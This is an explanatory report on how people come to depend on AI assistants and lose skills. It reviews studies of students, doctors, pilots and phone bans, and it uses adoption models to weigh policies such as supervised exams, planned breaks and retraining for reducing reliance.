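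Experiments that randomly steer people toward one kind of use avoid this problem. Contractor and Reyes found six, which used methods such as tutors that withhold answers, written guidance or a requirement to take notes. In four of them, people steered toward learning scored 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations higher on later tests than people who used the same AI without steering. In one of the other two, a tutor that guided students step by step taught them no more than ChatGPT did. In the other, students given written advice pasted questions into the assistant less but didn't score higher on exams.

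### Months and years of ordinary use

In the Contractor and Reyes experiment, everyone had the same amount of time, and most students used all of it. Those with AI spent less time writing and more time reading and searching. At home, a student can use AI to finish early and may not spend any of the saved time learning.

*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) studied AI use in Chinese secondary schools, with about 26,000 students according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Six months after students started using AI, their homework scores had risen by 18% and the average time per assignment had dropped from 64 to 45 minutes, but their scores on monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20%. Scores on the entrance exams for senior high school and university fell by 18% to 24%, though the full drop took about two years to appear.

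About 80% of the AI users finished their homework unusually fast with high scores, which suggests that AI was doing it. Users who spent as long on homework as students without AI lost little. However, students chose how to use AI, and some who had it do their homework may already have been losing interest in school. The study is stronger evidence about what happens to students who outsource their homework than about how AI affects a typical student.

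Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, looked for the same effect without knowing who used AI. They used ten years of records from ALEKS, a mathematics platform with more than four million students a year. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot in seconds, with graph problems, which require reading and moving parts of a plot on the screen.

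In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 26.9% relative to the time they spent on graph problems. It fell by 31.3% in high school and 9.0% in middle school, with no detectable drop in the fifth grade, where children probably have less access to chatbots. In supervised college placement tests, the time spent on the two kinds of problem did not diverge.

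On randomly chosen questions in the supervised tests, the odds of a correct answer on word problems fell by 25% relative to graph problems. A drop of that size would lower the share of students answering a question correctly from 60% to about 53%. In unsupervised tests, these relative odds rose by 85%, presumably because students were using AI.

The comparison helps rule out a weaker generation of students or a change to the platform as the explanation, because either should have affected both kinds of problem, in supervised and unsupervised tests alike. But the estimate, which rests on 6,698 supervised answers, is imprecise, and the true fall in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 44%. The researchers also could not follow individual students from their homework to the test, so they inferred that faster homework caused the weaker results.

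### Doctors who already had the skill

The best-known evidence of lost skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI systems can mark suspected growths on the screen during the procedure. Budzyń and colleagues studied how often 19 experienced doctors in Poland found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in the three months before and after their clinics introduced AI. They compared only procedures done without it. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 procedures after.

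A fall from 28.4% to 22.4% is large enough to matter to patients, but the 2025 study had no comparison group. Both periods were short, so a change in the patients or the season could have contributed. Doctors may also have chosen which patients to examine with AI, leaving the others for unaided procedures.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) added the step that the Polish study lacked. Thirteen doctors in Norway performed a total of 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The table shows the share of procedures in which they found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

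| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Afterwards their rate of detecting growths stayed above its starting level, but their patients in the last phase were older and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease, and both differences made growths more common. After adjustment for such differences, the rate was almost unchanged from the first phase. The experienced doctors' rate did not change significantly either.

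Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors may lose skill while they have AI and regain it once they stop using it. The Polish study tested doctors who were still using AI in some procedures, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped completely. That would be good news about recovery, but the experienced Norwegians got no measurable benefit from AI and may never have relied on it, in which case they had no lost skill to regain.

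The averages could also hide a brief loss of skill. Most doctors performed dozens of procedures in the last phase, and some performed over 200, so a dip in the first few weeks would barely change the averages. Sorting the procedures by time since AI was withdrawn would help show whether there was one.

The Norwegian results do not rule out a lasting loss either. The experienced doctors' detection rate started at 28%, and the margin of error for their later rate runs from 23% to 31%. Three of the seven less experienced doctors performed 25 procedures or fewer in the last phase. The study also had no group of doctors who never used AI, so the less experienced doctors' growing experience could have masked a loss.

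Early training with AI does not necessarily leave doctors worse at working alone. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective study of six doctors, those who had trained with AI did better in later independent work than those who had trained without it. With so few doctors, differences in talent or teaching could explain the result. But a benefit is plausible, because a system that points out growths shows trainees what to look for, as a supervisor would, while leaving them to steer the camera and judge what it shows.

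### Emotional dependence

People who turn to a chatbot for company or comfort can find it hard to give up even if they have lost no skill. Tests of unaided work would not detect this. Researchers instead ask people how lonely they are, how distressed they would be without the chatbot and whether their use interferes with the rest of their lives.

The largest early trial was the four-week study that Wang's model draws on. Researchers at OpenAI and MIT ran it in 2025 with nearly 1,000 people, whom they randomly assigned to use ChatGPT by text or by voice, and to talk about personal matters, impersonal ones or anything they liked. Heavier users were lonelier and more emotionally dependent, and they reported spending less time with others.

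Because people chose how much to use ChatGPT, the trial cannot show whether their use affected how they felt or the reverse. Everyone had access to ChatGPT, so the trial also cannot show how the same people would have felt without it. The browser-blocking trial by Zhao and colleagues tests that more directly, but the small drop in loneliness it found among mostly practical users may not apply to people who use a chatbot as a companion.

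In a model, emotional dependence would lower the exit rate δ, while skill loss would lower the value of working unaided. A person who has lost a skill needs practice, but a person who depends on a chatbot for comfort may need other people to turn to. A model that combined them into a single dependent group would wrongly predict the effect of, say, an employer offering only training.

### Turning test scores into rates for a model

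In Frigerio and colleagues' main example, lock-in is impossible if regular AI users keep more than about 73% of their skill. The table compares this threshold with how AI users in five studies scored without AI, as a percentage of the comparison group's scores or of the users' own earlier level.

| Study | Period of AI use | Unaided score, relative to comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | Minutes | 92% |
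| Shen and Tamkin | Up to 35 minutes | 75% |
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Base | Part of a 90-minute class | 83% |
| Polish colonoscopy study | Up to three months | 79% |
| Strömberg and colleagues, monthly exams | Six months | 80% |

All five figures are above the 73% limit for lock-in, but they overstate how much skill remains, because people with no training still get some test answers right. Contractor and Reyes's students answered about 30% of the questions correctly before they had studied anything. If untrained programmers would also have scored 30% on Shen and Tamkin's quiz, the programmers with AI scored 20 points above that baseline and the others 37. By this measure, the AI group had 54% of the comparison group's skill, well below the limit.

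The averages also mix people who handed over their thinking with people who didn't. The dependent group in a model should look more like the programmers who let the assistant write everything, who scored 39%, than like the whole AI group, which scored 50%. But the dependent group would have used AI for years, and none of these figures covers more than six months. The same data can support lock-in or rule it out, depending on how a modeller handles these points.

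The colonoscopy results allow a very rough estimate of how fast skill fades. The average unaided procedure after AI arrived took place about six weeks into the three-month period. If the whole 21% fall in detection was lost skill, and skill kept fading at that pace, it would halve in a little over four months. Krakauer estimated from older studies that skill halves in 48 days, but that was for skills people had stopped using altogether, and the Polish doctors still performed some procedures unaided. If a change in patients caused the fall, the estimate is meaningless.

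There is no comparable estimate for relearning. Bastani, Liu, and Shen and Tamkin tested people right after they used AI and did not follow them as they practised afterwards. Contractor and Reyes retested students after a week, but the students had not practised in between, so the second test measured forgetting. Using Huang and Vishnoi's model also requires knowing how quickly people change the share of work they delegate compared with how quickly they learn. An hour-long experiment is too short to measure either speed.

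Little of the evidence covers whole populations. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* points out that records of AI use come mostly from skilled workers and don't show what anyone is learning, while controlled experiments mostly test students and novices and don't show how people use AI over the long run. The Chinese and ALEKS studies come closest to filling this gap, but both cover only school and college students. An adult who learned to write reports twenty years ago may lose the skill more slowly than a pupil falls behind in learning it, and may relearn it faster.

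Measuring recovery will also take larger studies than measuring loss, because the gap shrinks as people recover. Suppose the 200 analysts' individual scores typically differ from their group's average by 10 points. The 10-point gap just after withdrawal would be easy to detect. If the measured gap a month later were 2 points, the true gap could be between zero and about 5, so the analysts might have regained anywhere from half of what they lost to all of it. Halving that uncertainty would take four times as many analysts.

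## Planning a return from widespread reliance

A school, firm or government has to decide whether it wants to reduce AI use before working out how. The answer can differ by task, and people who agree about the models can still disagree about whether to do so.

### Is it worth going back?

People who would leave reliance alone point to what AI users would lose. If AI caused the less experienced doctors' gain in the Norwegian colonoscopy study, taking it away would mean missing growths in seven or eight patients in every hundred. Limits would also fall hardest on people who use AI to get round a disability. People also stop needing some skills. Few can shoe a horse any more, and teaching every pupil to do it would waste their time.

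In *Cognitive Surrender*, the software engineer Osmani quotes the researcher Steven Shaw, who says that AI can improve judgment in many settings. Shaw is concerned about whether people can tell when AI is helping them think and when it is thinking for them.

People who favor acting to reduce reliance worry most about whether users can still check an assistant's work. Osmani's *Don't Outsource the Learning* describes an MIT study in which 83% of people who had written an essay with a language model could not quote a line of it afterwards. The study was small, and nothing depended on the essays. But a lawyer or engineer who knows that little about a document they have signed cannot defend it or notice that it is wrong.

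Dependent users are also vulnerable to outages and to decisions by suppliers and employers. On June 10, 2025, ChatGPT failed for many users for more than ten hours. A supplier can raise its prices or withdraw a product, and an employer can withdraw a tool at short notice, as Microsoft did with Claude Code.

Defenders of reliance reply that a firm can sign up with two suppliers, or run a model on its own computers, more cheaply than it can retrain its staff. Either arrangement deals well with outages. The firm can also have one assistant check another, but this works less well, because assistants trained on similar text can make the same mistake, and someone has to decide which is right when they disagree. Unaided people make mistakes too, though, and as AI improves, a human checker will catch fewer errors that matter.

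People can also easily misjudge how much time AI saves them. *Cognitive Debt*, an anonymous conference submission, cites an experiment in which software developers took 19% longer with AI but believed they were 20% faster. The experiment used tools from early 2025, and today's are much better, so the 19% is out of date. An employer should still time the work instead of asking staff how much time they save.

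In *let our brains rot but let them be ours*, Van Gerven Oei treats the alarm about lost thinking skills as a moral panic and sees the real danger in the aims of the big technology companies. On that view, the remedy is to change who controls the tools, and using them less would not address the danger.

Suppose an analyst writes 150 reports a year, and each takes two hours with AI and five without. Suppose 2% of the AI-assisted reports contain a serious error that only someone who can still write reports unaided would catch, and each missed error takes 50 hours to fix. The table compares three policies, assuming that writing one report in ten unaided is enough to keep the skill.

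| Policy | Extra writing time per year | Time lost to missed errors |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI for everything and let the skill go | 0 hours | 150 hours |
| Write one report in ten unaided | 45 hours | 0 hours |
| Write every report unaided | 450 hours | 0 hours |

With these numbers, regular practice is the best policy and full reversal is the worst. Full reversal would be worthwhile only if practice did not preserve the skill and errors were more than three times as common. An employer could replace these figures with its own measurements.

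Many organizations may therefore want to reduce dependence without reducing use. According to KopalniaWiedzy.pl, the analysis in *Large-Language Models as a Cognitive Virus* indicates that this is possible. In the worked example, 71% of users end up dependent. That share would fall to 38% if better habits halved the rate at which users become dependent and training doubled the rate at which they recover. With adoption held at 75%, the average unaided score would rise from 79 to 88 on the made-up scale used earlier.

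### How large a change the model requires

If an organization wants less use, the minimal model gives the size of the change it needs. When the reinforcement of independence, α, is greater than the exit rate, δ, the high-use state disappears only when the square of the transmission rate, β, falls below 4αδ. The table applies this to two populations with a δ of 0.10 and an α of 0.40 per month, one with a β of 0.45 and the other with a β of 0.60. Each row changes only one thing.

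| What changes | Starting from β = 0.45 | Starting from β = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission, β | Below 0.40 (down 11%) | Below 0.40 (down 33%) |
| Exit, δ | Above 0.127 (up 27%) | Above 0.225 (up 125%) |
| Reinforcement, α | Above 0.506 (up 27%) | Above 0.90 (up 125%) |
| Temporary push on use | To below about 18% of people | No push lasts |

Cutting β has more effect than raising δ or α by the same percentage, because the formula squares β. A 10% cut in β has the same effect as a 23% rise in δ or α. Raising α works slowly at first because it depends on independent people, who are few at 70% adoption. At that level, raising α to 0.506 lifts the monthly exit rate from 13.7% to 14.7%, while raising δ to 0.127 lifts it to 16.4%.

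In the first population, a temporary push can work because low use is stable. If a ban or a long break cuts adoption from 70% to 15%, the remaining users quit faster than they recruit new ones, and use keeps falling after the ban ends. The changes in the first three rows can also be temporary if they last until adoption falls below 18%.

In the second population β is already above the upper threshold of 0.50, so low use cannot last. If a ban cut use from 81% to 1% and then ended, more than half the population would be using AI again within three years. To keep use low, this population would have to make a permanent change, either lowering β by at least a sixth or raising δ and α by a total of 0.10.

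Several modest changes can replace one large one. If β starts at 0.45, a 5% cut is enough when δ and α each rise by 8%. If it starts at 0.60, the cut has to be 20% and the rises 25% each. An organization that cannot double its exit rate might still manage these smaller changes.

Helping dependent users recover can also end high use by itself. When dependent users cannot leave directly, both thresholds fall to two-sevenths of their earlier values, so a β of only 0.15 keeps 77% of people using AI. If training raised the share of dependent users who recover each month from 2% to 4%, the lower threshold would rise from 0.11 to 0.18, which is above 0.15, and high use would collapse. This works even if recovered users keep using AI, as long as they are able to stop.

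Because the rates are illustrative, a planner can use the model to compare kinds of measure but not to set targets.

### Why acting early costs less

Suppose β has gradually risen from 0.49 to 0.51, just past the upper threshold. Adoption then rises, slowly at first, and the cut in β needed to reverse this depends on how far adoption has already risen.

| Adoption when measures begin | β must fall below | Cut from 0.51 |
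|---|---|---|
| Close to 0% | 0.50 | 2% |
| 10% | 0.471 | 8% |
| 25% | 0.433 | 15% |
| 50% or more | 0.400 | 22% |

The required cut grows because each new user leaves one fewer independent person to draw others away from AI. In this model, the cut stops growing once half the population uses AI, so further delay doesn't make a return harder. Longer delay does make it harder in models with skill loss, because people who have used AI for longer need more practice to regain their earlier skill.

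In this example, adoption takes about ten years to rise from 1% to 10%. An organization would have plenty of time to act with little effort, but little reason to, because few people would be using AI. Someone who proposed a 2% cut at that stage would have to argue from a threshold that nobody had measured. A planner can still choose measures that are useful whether or not there is a threshold, such as keeping a few supervised exams.

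Much of this advice comes too late for offices where most people already use AI, but it can still help with tasks they do without it. An office that writes its emails with AI may still do its accounts by hand, so it can still act early on the accounts, when doing so takes less effort.

### Matching measures to the rates

The paper itself proposes "cognitive immunization". News Millenium lists its measures as doing tasks without help, taking planned breaks, checking, keeping up skills that don't depend on language models, reasoning actively, and teaching with the model as a support. Envisioning also lists reduced exposure. The next table matches these and some related measures to the rates they would change.

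| What changes | Measures that could change it |
|---|---|
| Transmission, β | Stop requiring staff to use AI; leave assistants off by default; set deadlines that people can meet without one |
| Exit, δ | Planned breaks; subscriptions that lapse unless the user renews them |
| Reinforcement, α | Supervised exams; paid time for unaided work; promotion for people who can work unaided |
| Slide into dependence | Tutors that give hints and withhold answers |
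| Return from dependence | Retraining; duties to check; software that asks for the user's own attempt first |
| Adoption itself | A temporary ban |

**Planned breaks** from AI have to last until a person can do better work than the assistant, or the person will still have good reason to go back to it. At the relearning speed in Lambiotte's model of skill loss, someone who starts with no skill needs about four and a half weeks to outperform an assistant at 0.6 on the skill scale, and eleven and a half weeks if the assistant is at 0.9. If the assistant does better work than any expert, no break is long enough, and a person would need some other reason to work unaided.

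Breaks can still help a whole population. Lambiotte let people occasionally try the other way of working at random, which could represent curiosity, newcomers or a tool that is temporarily unavailable. When people did this at 2% of their decisions, a reliant population returned to unaided work once the value of AI fell below 0.48, instead of 0.32. Random trials also let AI use spread among experts at a value of 0.82 instead of 1. Planned breaks push people only toward unaided work, so they should make a return easier without doing much to spread AI use.

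To check AI output, people need to know what errors look like. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) proposes that learners experience AI failures directly, not just hear about them. It applies the psychologist William McGuire's 1961 theory that exposure to weak versions of an argument prepares people to resist stronger ones, much as a vaccine does. In the research it draws on, short videos about manipulation techniques made people better at spotting manipulative content, at about five cents a view. Spotting a manipulative post is easier than finding a wrong figure in a tax return, though, so this kind of training probably helps most when people already know the subject.

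Osmani suggests writing down what you expect before reading the assistant's output, a habit that needs no training. A bookkeeper who has noted "profit up about 5%" will question a report showing a 50% rise. Unlike a rule to "check the output", this habit leaves a note that a manager can look at.

Preserved skills matter most among people who still work without AI. A town like the two compared earlier might instead have 180 experts among its 300 non-users and 350 among its 700 users. By Lambiotte's boundary, everyone there would end up using AI. Turning about 40 unskilled non-users into experts would reverse that, while getting the same result by training AI users would require training about 115 of them. A training budget aimed at the heaviest users would therefore do less to reverse the town's move towards AI.

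In the same model, slower skill loss makes lock-in less likely, but only faster relearning makes a return easier. An organization whose staff mostly still have the skill should therefore favour software that keeps them thinking, and one that has already lost it should favour training.

Schools can protect learning without banning assistants, as the Turkish experiment did with a tutor that gave hints. In *The Adolescence is Already Here*, a teacher describes replacing written assignments with video reflections and recorded conversations between friends, where students have to pause and think aloud. The essay gives one teacher's experience and no test results. Students could also read an assistant's answer aloud in these recordings, which would be harder to do in a conversation with the teacher.

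### What happened to pilots

Airline pilots are a useful precedent because machines took over most of their hands-on work decades ago. Pilots leave the autopilot on about 90% of the time, according to Acharya, a blogger. US investigators partly blamed the 2013 crash of an Asiana Airlines plane at San Francisco on the crew relying too much on automation it did not fully understand. Also in 2013, the US aviation regulator urged airlines to encourage pilots to fly by hand when conditions allowed.

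The psychologists Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann had 126 randomly chosen airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings a month, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total experience did. This supports regular unaided work, even for people with decades of experience. However, the study compared existing fleets and did not assign pilots to more or less hand flying, so other differences between the two jobs could have contributed.

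In 2014, Stephen Casner and three colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' handling of the controls was mostly intact, even among those who rarely practised it. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the plane's position without a map display or recognizing that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on did worse on these tasks.

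If office work is similar, writing an occasional report unaided may maintain a person's writing skills while their ability to tell whether the numbers add up fades between reports. What people do while the assistant is working would then matter as well as how often they switch it off, which favours checking duties over a yearly refresher course. Neither study tested a rule requiring practice, though, so the pilots are better evidence about how skills fade than about which policy preserves them.

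### What happened when schools took phones away

Schools have tested restrictions on phones much more thoroughly than restrictions on AI. In the largest randomized trial of phone restrictions, Alp Sungu and two colleagues studied nearly 17,000 students in higher education in India. Students whose institutions collected phones before class got grades 0.086 standard deviations higher, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 53rd percentile, and weaker students gained most.

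David Figlio and Umut Özek found that suspensions rose sharply when a large Florida school district began to enforce a phone ban. The rise faded after the first year, and test scores improved slightly in the second. An evaluation after only one year would have recorded the rise in suspensions but not the improvement in test scores.

A 2025 study by Victoria Goodyear and colleagues compared 1,227 pupils at 30 English schools with strict or permissive phone rules. Pupils at the strict schools used their phones about 40 minutes less during the school day but no less over the whole week, and their wellbeing was no better. The schools chose their own rules, so this is weaker evidence than the Indian trial. Still, it suggests that a rule covering only the school day may just move the habit to the evening.

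Classroom bans don't apply to work done at home, and this limit matters more for AI than for phones. Phones distract pupils during lessons, so taking them away for the lesson helps directly. AI does most of its damage to learning in homework, so a classroom ban that leaves homework unchanged could do less for learning than a phone ban does.

### Supervised exams and limits on AI in schools

A supervised exam is the strictest common limit on AI. Some institutions have returned to it because they could no longer trust the alternatives. In 2025, the University of Sydney divided its assessments into secure ones, which staff supervise in person, and open ones, in which students may use AI. The accountancy body ACCA decided to end most remote exams from March 2026. University bookshops in the United States sold many more paper exam booklets.

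Exams can raise α because they reward unaided skill. A pupil who knows that 60% of a grade depends on a supervised exam has a reason to do some homework without AI. But an exam does not teach the skill, and pupils who discover only in the exam that they lack it have no time left to learn it. Many of the Chinese pupils whom Strömberg and colleagues studied apparently let AI do their homework, even though closed-book exams would decide which schools and universities they could enter. Frequent short tests might work better if pupils get the results in time to act on them.

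In May 2025 China's education ministry barred primary pupils from using open-ended content generators on their own. The next month, several Chinese AI companies switched off photo recognition in their assistants during the university entrance exam so that students couldn't photograph a question and get an answer. This shows how quickly a few suppliers can remove a feature for a whole country, though the shutdown lasted only a few days and was not intended to change anyone's habits.

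Schools in South Korea began using AI textbooks in March 2025, after the government had promoted them heavily. In August the national assembly took away their status as official textbooks, and about half of the schools using them stopped within a term. Use fell quickly because it had spread by official decision rather than pupil demand, and because teachers still had the old textbooks and knew how to teach from them. Getting the same pupils to give up the chatbots on their own phones would be much harder.

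None of these national measures had a comparison group, so they cannot show whether pupils' unaided skills improved. The best evidence on limits still comes from experiments that changed how an assistant behaved, most of which lasted hours or weeks.

### When one school or firm quits alone

Suppose a firm of 1,000 people reduces its AI use to zero in a region where 70% of workers use AI. Each month, 1.5% of its staff leave and it replaces them from the local labour market, so about ten of the newcomers are AI users. In the minimal model with β at 0.45, two extra users a month were enough to remove the low-use state, so the firm drifts back. After a little over four years, half its staff use AI again, although none of its internal rules have changed.

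The low-use state would survive only if fewer than about 23% of newcomers were users. The firm could hire people who already work unaided, train every newcomer, or persuade other employers to change too. Hiring is the quickest, but if many firms tried it, they would run out of such people.

Competition adds to the pressure to keep using AI. A firm that writes its bids without AI may lose work to firms that use it, and its best staff may worry about falling behind. A school has a similar problem if its pupils compete for university places with pupils who use AI to get better homework grades. Some of this pressure disappears if everyone cuts back together, which is why the students in the social media experiment would pay for their whole group to quit but wanted money to quit alone.

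The group acting together does not always have to include everyone. If quitting spread the way conventions do in the simulations by Shymanski and colleagues, a few schools might achieve nothing for some time, and then a few more joining them might make a large difference. This pattern is more likely for a shared rule about disclosing AI use than for giving up a tool that saves time.

Quitting together also makes relearning easier. In Lambiotte's model, someone who quits alone usually goes back to AI, but a large group can succeed. Suppose everyone has lost their skill, AI is again worth 0.6, and 90% quit at once. In the model's averaged equations, AI use first climbs from 10% to about 24%, because the quitters' work is poor. After about six weeks, their average skill passes 0.6 and AI use falls. Lambiotte found that these equations predict lock-in too often, so the full model should be at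 least as favourable to recovery. The difficult part is getting 90% of people to persist through those six weeks together.

### When nobody is left to teach the skill

A plan can fail because it starts after the last people who could teach the skill have gone. Suppose 400 people in a firm need retraining, and each teacher can retrain four people every six months alongside their own job. With 50 teachers, the firm finishes in a year. With five teachers, it takes ten years, unless some of the people they train go on to teach. If half of them do, it takes two years. If the five teachers retire before the programme begins, the firm has to find teachers elsewhere, and there may be none if other firms have lost the skill too.

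Teaching also affects how fast each person learns. In the model by Park and colleagues, someone with no skill never recovers without teaching. If skills fade as in the earlier example, regaining half the skill takes about ten years with the amount of teaching the researchers assumed, and about 15 years with a tenth as much.

An organization can preserve its ability to work without AI, with little sacrifice, by deciding early who will keep those skills. A hospital might have two doctors in each department do a fixed share of procedures without AI and supervise trainees. Those procedures would be slower and the doctors might miss some growths, so the hospital would have to decide how much of that risk patients should bear. Practicing on simulators would remove the risk to patients, but it is less like the real job.

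Written instructions and recorded lessons also remain after people leave, and AI can teach. In one learning experiment, ChatGPT's hints worked about as well as a human tutor's. Losing human teachers may therefore be a smaller obstacle than the models assume, at least for subjects such as school mathematics, where a learner can tell whether an answer is right. It would still be a serious obstacle for skills that people learn by working beside someone.

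### When a ban hides use

A ban can lower recorded use more than actual use. Suppose a company blocks assistants on its network, and its logs show use falling from 70% of staff to 10%. If another 25% have moved to their own phones, actual use is 35%. That is above the 18% tipping point, so use will climb back when the company lifts the block, and managers who relied on the logs will not know why.

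People evaded the rules in this way in Shen and Tamkin's pilots and during Italy's ChatGPT ban. Hidden use also harms the company, because people who hide it don't ask colleagues whether an answer looks right and may paste confidential material into personal accounts that the company cannot inspect.

On the other hand, secrecy may lower β, because colleagues who cannot see someone using AI are less likely to copy them. But they may mistake the hidden user's output for unaided work and wonder why they are so slow. That would make independent work look harder than it is and weaken support for it.

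Anonymous surveys give a better estimate of use than logs do, and short supervised tasks show whether people can still work alone. A company could also openly allow AI for some tasks and forbid it for a few, where it explains why and can check whether people comply. People are more likely to accept a rule that still lets them use AI for the emails they hate writing.

### When measures end too early

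In the worked example with β at 0.45, measures have to last until use falls below 18%. How long that takes depends on how far the measures push β below the lower threshold of 0.40.

| β while the measures last | Time for use to fall from 70% to 18% |
|---|---|
| 0.39 | 9 years 4 months |
| 0.35 | 3 years |
| 0.30 | 1 year 8 months |
| 0.20 | 11 months |

A policy that only just passes the threshold works too slowly to be much use to managers or ministers. The decline slows as use passes 50%, where recruitment and exit nearly balance, and use can appear to have settled. A year of strong measures may therefore cost less in total than nine years of weak ones.

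Suppose a company holds β at 0.30 for one year. Use falls from 70% to 38%, and managers declare success and end the measures. But use is still above the tipping point, so it starts to rise at once and passes 60% about 19 months later. Eight more months of the same measures would have made the reduction last.

People who have stopped using AI but still work badly without it will find it attractive as soon as it is available again. Before a company lifts its restrictions, it should therefore test how well people work unaided and compare their results with those of people who never stopped practising. It should also bring use some way below the tipping point first, because in a group of 50 people a few chance decisions can push use back above it.

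Where β is above the upper threshold, no end date is safe for measures such as a school's supervised exams and unaided lessons. The school would have to continue them unless β fell.
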